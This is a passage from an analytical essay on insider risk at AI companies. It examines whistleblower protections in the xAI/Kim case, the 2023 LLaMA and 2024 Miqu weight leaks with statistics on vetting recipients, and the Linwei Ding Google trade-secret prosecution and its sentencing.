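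According to the complaint, Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and fired Kim on September 15, 2025, the week Kim was due to present his work to the company's leaders. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the meeting by phone and objected. Hendrycks might be a valuable witness, but he is not disinterested, because he founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that has since made Kim its president. The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered requests for comment, nor did Ba, who left xAI in February 2026.

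The claims remain allegations, and no ruling on them has been reported. Kim repeated the main ones to the New York City Council in October 2026 (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). A SpaceX manager at the same hearing said she did not know about the firing. Even if Kim loses, his case does not belong in a count of leaks, because everyone he is said to have warned before the firing worked for xAI or advised it.

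### What the law protects

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which let owners of trade secrets sue under federal law, also gave whistleblowers immunity. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal, and it protects contractors as well as employees. An employer that omits notice of the immunity from a worker's confidentiality agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the Act.

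This immunity covers an engineer who believes a laboratory has lied to a regulator and gives the documents to the state's attorney general, but not one who gives them to a newspaper. It does not cover warning about something dangerous but legal, or breaking into files the engineer had no right to open. It also protects people only from liability over trade secrets, so a company could still fire them unless another law forbade it.

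In California, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, whether to a government agency or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. An employment law firm's page, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that a win for the engineer, Kim, could reinforce the protection for people who report internally. But Kim's lawyers have to present his safety warnings as reports of lawbreaking. They cite, among other laws, a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to a person known to be planning violence. A court may doubt that a chatbot's developer knows this about a particular user, though Kim need only show that he reasonably believed the law was being broken. The section also exempts action against employees who violate the confidentiality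 of trade secrets, which gives companies a reason to describe a disclosure as a trade-secret violation.

California's SB 53, which requires developers to report serious safety incidents, partly closes this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and don't have to raise the matter internally first. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous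 internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how they are handling the report.

SB 53 took effect too late to protect Kim. If it had applied, it might have covered his warnings about biological weapons, since he had moved full-time to the safety team, but it probably would not have covered his report on racial bias. An engineer outside safety work who discovered the same biological weapons danger might have no claim under the statute. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

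There is still no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. A bipartisan bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would forbid retaliation against people who report AI-related violations or security vulnerabilities. It could cover a memo like Aschenbrenner's, because it defines a vulnerability as a lapse that might let someone acquire AI technology by theft or other means. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* summarises the remedies, which include reinstatement and double the lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter, and describes restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as discouraging people from coming forward. But by June 2026 the bill had not moved since its referral to a committee in May 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current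 term ends in January 2027.

### Telling disclosure from theft

Companies can reply that anyone who leaks can claim a public purpose. Meta's spokesperson said in 2025 that its policy forbids leaks "no matter the intent". One reason for such a blunt rule is that a thief caught with files could claim they were evidence for a regulator. Motives are also often mixed. Kim is seeking damages that include lost shares, and Aschenbrenner's views on AI became the basis of an investment business. This doesn't make their warnings insincere, but it does show that a company can learn little from motive alone. Publication also reaches everyone, including rivals and foreign states. If Aschenbrenner had published his memo on weak security, thieves might have used it as a guide.

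The reply is much weaker against disclosures to a board, a regulator or a lawyer, who can look into a warning without publishing it. A fair test would therefore start with who received the information, which is usually easier to establish than a state of mind. The next questions would be whether the content revealed danger or wrongdoing, and whether the person released more than the warning needed. Motive would count mainly where there is outside evidence of it, such as a payment or a job offer. Whether the person had tried internal channels would matter most if they went to the press, and less if those channels led to the people under suspicion. Trying them should not be required before going to a regulator, since SB 53 does not require it.

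| Conduct | Recipient | Content | Motive | Internal channels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security memo | OpenAI's board | Weak protection against theft | To warn, by his account | Used | Internal warning, not a breach |
| Aschenbrenner's planning document | Three outside researchers | Safety ideas; confidentiality disputed | To get comments, by his account | Not a complaint, so not needed | At most a breach of company rules |
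| Kim's reports | xAI's managers, lawyers and safety adviser | Dangers and bias in Grok | To warn, by his account | Used | Internal warning, if the claims are true |
| The Meta leaks of 2025 | People outside Meta | Confidential information, details not published | Unknown | Unknown | Breach of company rules; public interest not shown |
| The invented engineer's data proportions | A rival | A valuable secret, no danger revealed | To help the new employer | Not used | Misappropriation |

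The test excludes fewer cases than the third view suggests. It excludes Aschenbrenner's memo, Kim's reports, and any engineer who changes jobs and takes only skill. Ding's case remains because he copied Google's designs for his own business plans, which no view of the public interest would excuse. The LLaMA leak also remains. Whoever posted the weights may have believed that everyone should have them, but releasing the entire model went far beyond what a warning would need.

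The cases this argument excludes still affect how well a company can protect itself. Companies learn of some breaches from employees who are willing to report what they see. Staff who see a colleague lose their job after warning the board may keep quiet the next time, even if they notice a theft.

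## Meta's LLaMA leak: did approving each recipient protect the model?

Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 is an unusually simple test of vetting, because Meta protected the weights almost entirely by choosing who received them. An approved researcher downloaded the files to a computer that Meta neither owned nor monitored. After that, keeping the weights from leaking depended only on the researcher's discretion and the computer's security.

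### The week between the announcement and the leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on February 24, 2023, announced four versions of the model, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta argued that few researchers had the resources to train and run the largest language models, which held back work on faults such as bias and false statements, and that smaller models would let more people do this work. Meta licensed LLaMA for noncommercial research only and said it would grant access case by case.

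On March 3 someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be March 2, and gives the poster's username as "llamanon". A torrent lets people download files in pieces from one another's computers, so the owner has no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that several torrents were soon circulating. Meta had published the model's code on GitHub, and someone proposed adding a torrent link to LLaMA's page there, saying this would "save bandwidth". Analytics India Magazine took the proposal as a dig at Meta's application process, since it came with a link to the application form.

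Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), published the transcript of a March 6 interview with The Verge. Presser had begun downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and noticed a working download link in one of the files. By Presser's account, Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who left it there by accident, and it fetched the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, all four versions total about 236 gigabytes, so a full copy would take about 18 minutes.

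Presser publicised the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes putting a complete copy of the model on another company's servers, and assumed that thousands of people downloaded it from there. The link still worked after the torrent was public, so Meta had either not yet looked inside the torrent or not acted on what it found.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended sharing models with researchers as a balance between responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

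### What Meta checked, and whether it could trace the leaker

Applicants filled in an online form. Meta said it would consider academic researchers, people affiliated with organisations in government and civil society, and industry laboratories anywhere in the world. It does not seem to have published what applicants had to prove or how anyone checked it.

Meta's approval process did keep some people out. 80 Level reported complaints from industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts that Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told senators in September 2023 that "we vetted the people who could download the model" (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). But confirming that someone is a genuine researcher does not show that they will keep a secret. Many AI researchers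 believe that models should be open, so a process that approves researchers may approve a good number of people who object to restricting access.

Presser thought Meta could trace the leak. If it had generated a separate link for each approved applicant, it only had to look up the one in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier that Meta used to track down leakers. Neither account comes from Meta. Even if both are right, the identifier would lead to the approved applicant, who might have passed the link to a colleague or lost control of an email account.

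Meta has not said whether it identified who leaked the model. No lawsuit, prosecution or other penalty over the leak has become public. Meta could not dismiss a researcher at a university, but it could have sued for breach of the licence, complained to the person's employer or refused access to later models. If it did any of these, it did so privately, so other recipients had no reason to think they would be punished for leaking.

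The takedown notices achieved little. Meta asked GitHub to remove one user's LLaMA repository as an unauthorised distribution of its property, and Vice found the repository offline. The head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, warned users not to upload the weights. Such notices work on companies that host files and want to stay within the law, but they do not remove copies from private computers. Days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine found that the original torrent was still available.

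The notices may have discouraged some businesses from building on the leaked weights. That would fit the view of Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who told CyberScoop at the time that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

### The senators' questions

On June 6, 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), the senior Republican and the Democratic chair of a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used to stop the model spreading, and whether it had assessed the risk of a leak beforehand. They also asked how Meta had tracked copies since then and whether it had changed its sharing policy. They set a deadline of June 15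 for a reply.

*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Josh Hawley's office, said that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". The senators may have been right, but they wrote before Meta had answered, and the leak alone is weak evidence of careless vetting if the list of recipients was long.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, VentureBeat reported, but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. Meta does not appear to have published a reply. It sent written responses to the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2024, but these answered the committee's own questions after the September hearing.

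The best-known figure is from July 2023, when Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. That figure counts requests rather than approvals, and many of the requests probably came after the leak. Approving one in 100 would have produced 1,000 recipients, and one in 20 would have produced 5,000. Meta has apparently never disclosed how many people had the weights on the day of the leak, how it vetted those people, or whose link was in the torrent.

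### Why a long list of recipients is hard to trust

The earlier calculation for employees who can open the same file also applies to outside recipients. If each recipient independently keeps the weights secret with probability *p*, all *n* do so with probability *p*ⁿ. In the table, *p* is 0.999, so one recipient in 1,000 would leak. The last column gives the highest leak rate that still gives a 95% chance of secrecy.

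| Recipients | Chance that all keep the secret | Chance of at least one leak | Leak rate needed for 95% secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1 in 19,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1 in 97,500 |

At this level of reliability, a leak is more likely than not once there are 693 recipients. It is hard to imagine an application form, or even an interview, bringing the leak rate down to one person in 97,500. If Meta approved 1,000 people, 999 may have behaved as they promised, so the LLaMA leak is weak evidence about the typical recipient.

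The formula covers only the first leak, which is the one that matters for model weights. Once Presser's copy was online, the other recipients on Meta's list could no longer protect the model by keeping their own copies private.

Real recipients are not independent, partly because they all passed the same checks, and this can make the formula's result too high or too low. Suppose Meta's checks were equally likely to be good, giving *p* = 0.9999, or poor, giving *p* = 0.9981. The average *p* is still 0.999, but the chance that 1,000 recipients all keep the secret is 90% with good checks and 15% with poor ones, which averages to 53% rather than the formula's 37%. The formula is therefore too pessimistic on average but far too optimistic for a developer with poor checks.

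Recipients also influence one another. A recipient may see little harm in posting the model first if they expect it to leak soon anyway, and may worry less about the consequences if they have seen an earlier leaker go unpunished. Both effects make a leak more likely than the formula implies.

The number of recipients may be too low, because approved researchers may put the files on a server where students and colleagues whom Meta never checked can copy them. Anyone who broke into that server could also copy the weights, even if all its users were trustworthy.

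Vetting looks better if the risk is concentrated in a few people. If 999 recipients were certain to keep the secret and the last had an even chance of leaking it, the overall risk would be 50%, and refusing that one applicant would remove it. But that applicant is hard to recognise, and publications and a university address are probably little help.

A developer can keep researchers from leaking a model's weights by letting them use the model without receiving the weights. The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering such access through an online interface or on its own restricted machines. At the September hearing another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, recommended similar work by Toby Shevlane on "structured access" to powerful models. One of Shevlane's ideas was to let outside researchers study versions of a model saved at earlier stages of its training. Researchers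 can do less with a model when they don't have its weights, and Hawley and Blumenthal accepted that having the full model allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit.

### A similar leak at Mistral

A year later, a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in much the same way. It spread from 4chan under the name "Miqu", according to The Decoder. On January 31, 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed where it had come from in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised (its weights were rounded to make the files smaller) and watermarked (it carried a hidden mark of its origin).

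Mistral chose its customers, but one of those customers chose the person who leaked. A short list of recipients is therefore misleading. Suppose a developer approves ten companies and each lets 50 people handle the files. If each person has a 99.9% chance of keeping the files secret, the chance that all 500 do is 61%. A developer who counted only the ten companies would put it at 99%.

Mistral disclosed more than Meta did, since it said publicly what kind of insider was responsible. The watermark may have helped it find out, though Mensch did not say so. But the post named neither the employee nor the customer, and no penalty for either has become public. A customer could lose its contract and access, so it has more reason than a university researcher to control its staff. Mensch played down the loss by calling the model old and saying Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". But The Decoder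 reported that early testers found it matched or beat Mistral's strongest openly released model in most tests.

### Did Meta want the gate to hold?

Meta may never have cared much about keeping LLaMA from spreading. The original announcement said Meta was "publicly releasing" the model as part of its commitment to open science. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that LeCun had called open models key to the company's commercial success. A week after their letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use, and in July Meta made Llama 2 free to download. The leak may even have helped Meta, since the first model caught on with developers only after it leaked, according to Fortune (2024).

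Other evidence suggests that the restrictions were real. If Meta had wanted everyone to have the weights, it would have had little reason to refuse applicants, close the leaked link or send takedown notices. LeCun told the senators that the first LLaMA "was not made open source" and that the limited release was a way to test what people might use it for. Fortune reported that Meta was still debating in the summer of 2023 whether to release Llama 2, so it had probably not settled on open release in February. Meta made its later decisions after seeing how developers took to the leaked model, so those decisions are a poor guide to its earlier intentions.

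Meta probably wanted to limit access to LLaMA but could tolerate a leak, so it set up an approval process that took little effort. The leak is therefore weak evidence about how well a developer could protect weights it considered dangerous. Such a developer would presumably check applicants more carefully and approve fewer of them. Approving fewer may matter more, because cutting the list from 1,000 people to 100 is easier than finding people who are ten times as reliable.

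Opinions from 2023 about the harm the leak would do are dated now that anyone can download far more capable models. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public, and the senators feared that criminals would use it for fraud, spam and malware. Presser expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. LeCun told the Intelligence Committee that harm from earlier open language models "has not materialized so far". If the leak did little damage, it was because LLaMA was not very dangerous, and approving each recipient would have protected a dangerous model no better.

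The case is even weaker evidence about employees. Presser did not think the leaker worked for Meta, because the link in the torrent seemed to come from the application process, which an employee with access to the files probably would not have needed. The 37% chance that 1,000 outsiders would keep the weights secret does not apply to 1,000 staff, who have more to lose and might be much more reliable. But the leak does not show that staff would have kept the secret either, since the number who could copy the weights is not public. The LLaMA breach was also obvious because the leaker posted the model for anyone to download, whereas an employee who stole weights for a single buyer would have good reason to hide the theft.

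## The Google chip-secrets case: how soon theft was noticed and how it was punished

Google had far more control over Linwei Ding than Meta had over the people who received LLaMA. Ding was a salaried engineer who used a Google laptop on Google's network, and he had signed a code of conduct that, according to prosecutors, forbade what he did. He still copied the company's files for about 11 months, and Google did not discover the copying until 19 months after it began.

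### Two jobs at once

Ding studied in China, moved to California at 23 and worked at two chip-design companies, Marvell and Cadence, before Google hired him in May 2019. The Wire China's detailed account of the trial includes nothing from those years that a hiring check should have caught. His first known contact with a recruiter in China came in August 2020, over a year after he joined Google. In 2021 and early 2022, the recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little result.

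In April 2022 the recruiter put Ding in touch with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing data-security startup that wanted a chief technology officer. The two spoke in May. On May 21 Ding made his first upload, copying 129 documents from his work laptop to a personal cloud account. In June Rongshu offered him the post at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,000, and he accepted without leaving Google.

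That August, Yuan asked Ding about Google's internal library of documents and suggested that he describe it to Rongshu's engineers. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. California law makes much the same distinction for engineers who change employers, but Ding still worked at Google and already had the documents.

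He then stayed in China from October 29, 2022, to March 25, 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the first indictment, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*. He took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu, where potential investors heard that he was its chief technology officer and owned a fifth of its stock.

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023, after several well-known venture capital firms declined to invest. By the end of May he was running his own company, Zhisuan, and had applied to MiraclePlus, a startup incubator in Beijing. MiraclePlus wanted references, so Ding named a Google vice president he had never met. Prosecutors said he had set up an email account in the vice president's name and, the day before the incubator was due to phone, installed voice-changing software. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus admitted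 him and agreed on November 20 to take a 7% stake in Zhisuan. Four days later he presented the company to investors in Beijing, promising on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for China.

Google could have found more by checking Ding again during his employment than it could when it hired him. By November 2023 he had a registered company in Shanghai with employees, and MiraclePlus had published a biography of him that touted his work at Google. Google might have found this by searching public sources for everyone with access to the chip designs. A questionnaire about outside work probably would have missed it, because Ding lied when an investigator asked him directly.

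### What Ding took, and why the counts differ

Much of the material concerned clustering, which Ding also worked on at Google. A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work of training it among thousands of chips and need software to keep them all busy. Prosecutors described one part of Google's software, the Cluster Management System, as the "brain" of its supercomputing data centres because it assigns the jobs. Ding and Yuan pitched a cluster management system to investors in the spring of 2023.

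Published accounts give several figures for how much he took, and most of them measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 files | Confidential files uploaded | First indictment, March 2024 |
| Over 1,000 files | The same, after further investigation | Superseding indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything the government said he transferred | Trial, January 2026 |
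| 105 documents | Those said to contain trade secrets | Trial |
| 2,425 pages, or "more than two thousand" | Pages said to contain trade secrets | Trial and announcement of the verdict |

Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Ding transferred 1,255 documents and that the case focused on 105 of them. These alleged secrets made up about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages. Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category, for a total of 14 counts. Bloomberg Government reported from the opening statements that Ding transferred 14,000 files, but that figure is evidently the number of pages.

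The end date also differs slightly between sources. In the first indictment, the uploads continue until May 2, 2023, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* dates the thefts proved at trial from May 2022 to April 2023.

Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents in the first three months, May to July 2022, including 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets, according to The Wire China. If Google had noticed by the end of that summer, it could have stopped him from taking the other 50.

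### How Google found out

Google's security staff testified that one system logs about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. At that rate, the tracking software would have recorded about two billion events over the months in which Ding copied files, and his 1,255 uploads were fewer than one in a million of them. A usable system has to leave nearly all events unflagged, because if it wrongly flagged even one in 10,000, investigators would have 600 false alarms to look into every day.

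Ding also made the material harder to recognise. Google's software for preventing data loss relied partly on identifying details attached to its documents, and his way of copying left those details out of the copies, according to Matt Linton of Google's security team.

Google's security staff first noticed a problem in early December 2023, more than 18 months after Ding's first upload. They found that he had put 66 files from his work computer into his personal cloud storage. Some files contained information about other employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit his colleagues. On December 8 an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Fuller closed the case after Ding denied having another job or looking for one and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential Google documents from his own devices.

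Ding took that call in China, where it was one in the morning. He had given his badge to an intern to scan at the office, so Google's door records made him appear to be in California. His laptop's internet address would have shown that he was in China, but Google, which had both records, did not compare them. The intern testified that Ding had not mentioned raising money for a startup. The intern also had an innocent explanation for scanning the badge, testifying that people often did this for colleagues after Google required staff to return to the office.

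According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. The download therefore came after the interview and the statement about deleted files.

On the night of December 28, someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access to its internal network within an hour, and its investigators then found hundreds of earlier uploads in his laptop's logs. But Google did not lock the laptop until the next morning, after Ding had entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of the laptop's files.

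Google detected only the 66 files on its own, and misread them, so The Next Web is only partly right to credit it with detecting the theft. The more important discovery depended on a stranger and on Ding's decision to give a presentation advertising what he had taken. If he had sold the files privately, Google might never have looked at the older logs. The case therefore supports only part of the argument that logging makes staff trustworthy. The logs showed what Ding had done once Google had a reason to examine them, but for 19 months they did not prompt it to look.

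Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". The criticism seems fair for December 2023, when Google had a suspect and let him go after he had one conversation and signed a document. Google's failure to spot the theft in 2022 is harder to judge, since it had no suspect then and would have had to find several hundred uploads among about two billion events.

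Nobody had been looking for the theft for 19 months, and the delay nearly let Ding leave for China. Google referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024. Agents learned that he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and they searched his house and took his passport on January 6. China does not extradite its own citizens, so if the tip had arrived two weeks later, he would probably have been indicted but never tried. A federal grand jury indicted Ding on March 5, and agents arrested him the next day, two months after Google's referral.

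### The defence

Ding's lawyers admitted that he had copied the documents. They disputed that these were trade secrets and that he meant to use them to benefit his startup or China.

Much of the defence attacked how Google had guarded its information. Many of the 105 documents were open to over 160,000 people, and some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence also said that Google had already published some of the information in patents and that its confidentiality labels made no sense. One document marked confidential was a cartoon, and Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said of the labels that "no one seemed to know what the system was".

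Whatever the argument's legal merit, such broad access is a real weakness. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one person in 10,000 would steal a valuable file in a given year, so a document open to 160,000 people would be stolen by 16 of them each year. Broad access also gives a defendant an argument in court. The jury still found Google's measures reasonable enough, so a thief can be convicted even when the company left the documents open to most of its staff.

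The defence also disputed what the documents were worth. Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich compared them to a single piece of a puzzle, whose value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on the rest. Defence expert Steve Novak found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors' experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years to develop. Both sides may have been largely right, since documents that fall well short of a complete design can still save a competitor years of work.

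Ding's lawyers said the notes were meant to help him remember his own work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Fondo argued in closing that Ding had not used the documents, passed them on or offered them for sale. Prosecutors answered that the dates of the copying matched the startup's progress, and that Ding uploaded more when investors wanted more technical detail. The December 2023 download is also hard to explain as simple note-keeping, since he made it shortly before a planned move to China.

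The jurors did not hear what Ding had told the FBI on the day of the search, because agents had not read him his rights. Court documents show he told the agents that he had taken notes on confidential matters only for his career and that he had not tried to sell anything. On January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

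Prosecutors had added the seven espionage counts in February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* cites a presentation in which Ding quoted Chinese policies on AI, and an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai in which he wrote that Zhisuan's product would help China bring its computing infrastructure up to the international level. At trial, prosecutors also showed that Ding had sought state bodies as customers and investors. In November 2023 he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10 million yuan.

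The difficulty was that a theft is economic espionage only if the thief has the required intent or knowledge when taking the secret. Ding had finished uploading by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies dated from that autumn. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, said at a hearing in May 2026 that it was "too great a leap" to infer the earlier intent from the later meetings.

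Prosecutors responded that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state from the start. They also argued that the December 2023 download was itself a theft, committed when he was already in touch with state bodies. Chhabria was not persuaded that moving stolen files to another device could count as stealing them again. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that he also told the prosecutors they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets.

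On June 29, Chhabria upheld the theft counts, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Earlier that month he had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On August 20 he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

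Chhabria ruled only that the evidence did not connect the Chinese state to the thefts the jury had considered. He did not find that Ding had avoided the state. The same meetings might have been enough to show a connection if Ding had still been uploading in November 2023. If he had handed the files to a state-owned company, prosecutors could have charged that separately, because the statute also covers sending or delivering a secret.

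It is much better for a company to catch a thief early and keep its secret, even though this will often leave prosecutors without an espionage case because the thief may not yet have found a foreign buyer.

### A sentence of less than a year

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that they also cited Chhabria's findings that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his startup going.

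On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, about a tenth of the ten-year maximum for a single count. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release after prison and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Miller gives it as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) as $25,000, both far below the maximum fine.

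Ding's sentence, one day short of a year, may help him avoid deportation. US immigration law can treat theft as an aggravated felony if the sentence is at least a year, and a permanent resident convicted of an aggravated felony has very little chance of avoiding deportation. Chhabria's reason for choosing that length is not publicly known, and Ding could still lose his residence permit on other grounds.

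The theft also had consequences for Ding beyond his prison term. He lost his job at Google, spent over two and a half years under investigation or prosecution, and now has seven felony convictions. This supports the claim that insiders have a good deal to lose. But by the end, the threat of losing his job could hardly deter him, because he had already decided to resign and move to China. He seems to have been aware of the legal danger. In the autumn of 2023, when an employee praised Zhisuan's pitch, Ding replied that he would not dare return to the United States for some time. The prospect of punishment did not persuade him to stop, though it may have encouraged him to leave.

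In October 2026 the US State Department also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, under a law aimed at foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists Zhisuan and four investment entities that bear MiraclePlus's Chinese name, Qiji Chuangtan. Rongshu, which employed Ding during most of the uploads, is not on the list. The Chinese government strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

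Sanctions can reach a company that American courts could not easily punish, and they may make other investors ask where a founder's technology came from. They also require much less proof than a conviction does. Prosecutors had described MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding deceived, since he gave it a false reference. But he told the incubator's audience that he meant to reproduce Google's platform, so its managers had reason to ask questions.

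Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex reported in October. Prosecutors could in principle appeal the acquittal on the espionage counts, and if they won, the jury's verdict could be restored without a new trial. As of August, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal.

### The longer sentence of Chenguang Gong

Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company in the Los Angeles area, received 46 months for one count of theft of trade secrets, almost four times what Ding received for seven counts. Gong had pleaded guilty, which normally shortens a sentence. In July 2025 he admitted copying more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to his own storage devices in the spring of 2023. Some described sensors that detect missile launches from space or help military aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles.

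Much of the difference probably comes from how the courts valued the theft. Federal judges must consult sentencing guidelines, though they need not follow them. Under the guidelines, each offence has a base level that rises with the loss the thief caused or intended, and the final level determines a range of months in prison. Prosecutors put the loss Gong intended at more than $3.5 million. The table shows how a loss of that size changes the range for a first offender, ignoring other adjustments.

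| Step | Offence level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets with no loss | 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Loss of more than $3.5 million adds 18 levels | 24 | 51 to 63 |
| Prompt guilty plea removes 3 levels | 21 | 37 to 46 |

Gong's 46 months is at the top of the last range. Ding's lawyers argued for the first range, and Chhabria went slightly above it. A trade secret has no market price, so this part of a sentence depends on an estimate. If a thief is caught before using the material, the estimate depends largely on what the court thinks the thief intended to do with it.

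A judge could reasonably weigh other differences between the cases. Gong's files could have helped an enemy defeat military equipment, while Ding's were about commercial data centres. Gong had applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programmes between 2014 and 2022, whereas the only application that prosecutors described in Ding's case came at the end. Chhabria, who had sat through the trial, thought little of Ding's ability to carry out his plans.

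In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski took a secret from Google's self-driving car programme before joining Uber. He was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months in prison, a term between the other two sentences. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that he also had to pay $756,499 in restitution, and that the judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. Levandowski never served the term because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

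An engineer thinking of stealing from an AI company could draw very different conclusions from the sentences in these three cases. Gong's is a reason for caution, while Ding's suggests that a court may be lenient towards someone who has not yet profited. Evidence about deterrence suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment, and the engineer can't learn much about that chance from the sentences. Ding's case is discouraging for companies in this respect, because he was careless enough to advertise and still went undiscovered for 19 months.

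### Three engineers charged in 2026

Google's monitoring worked better in another case from the same period, if prosecutors are right. In February 2026 they announced the indictment of three Silicon Valley engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The secrets concerned the security of computer processors, and the engineers allegedly sent some of them to Iran.

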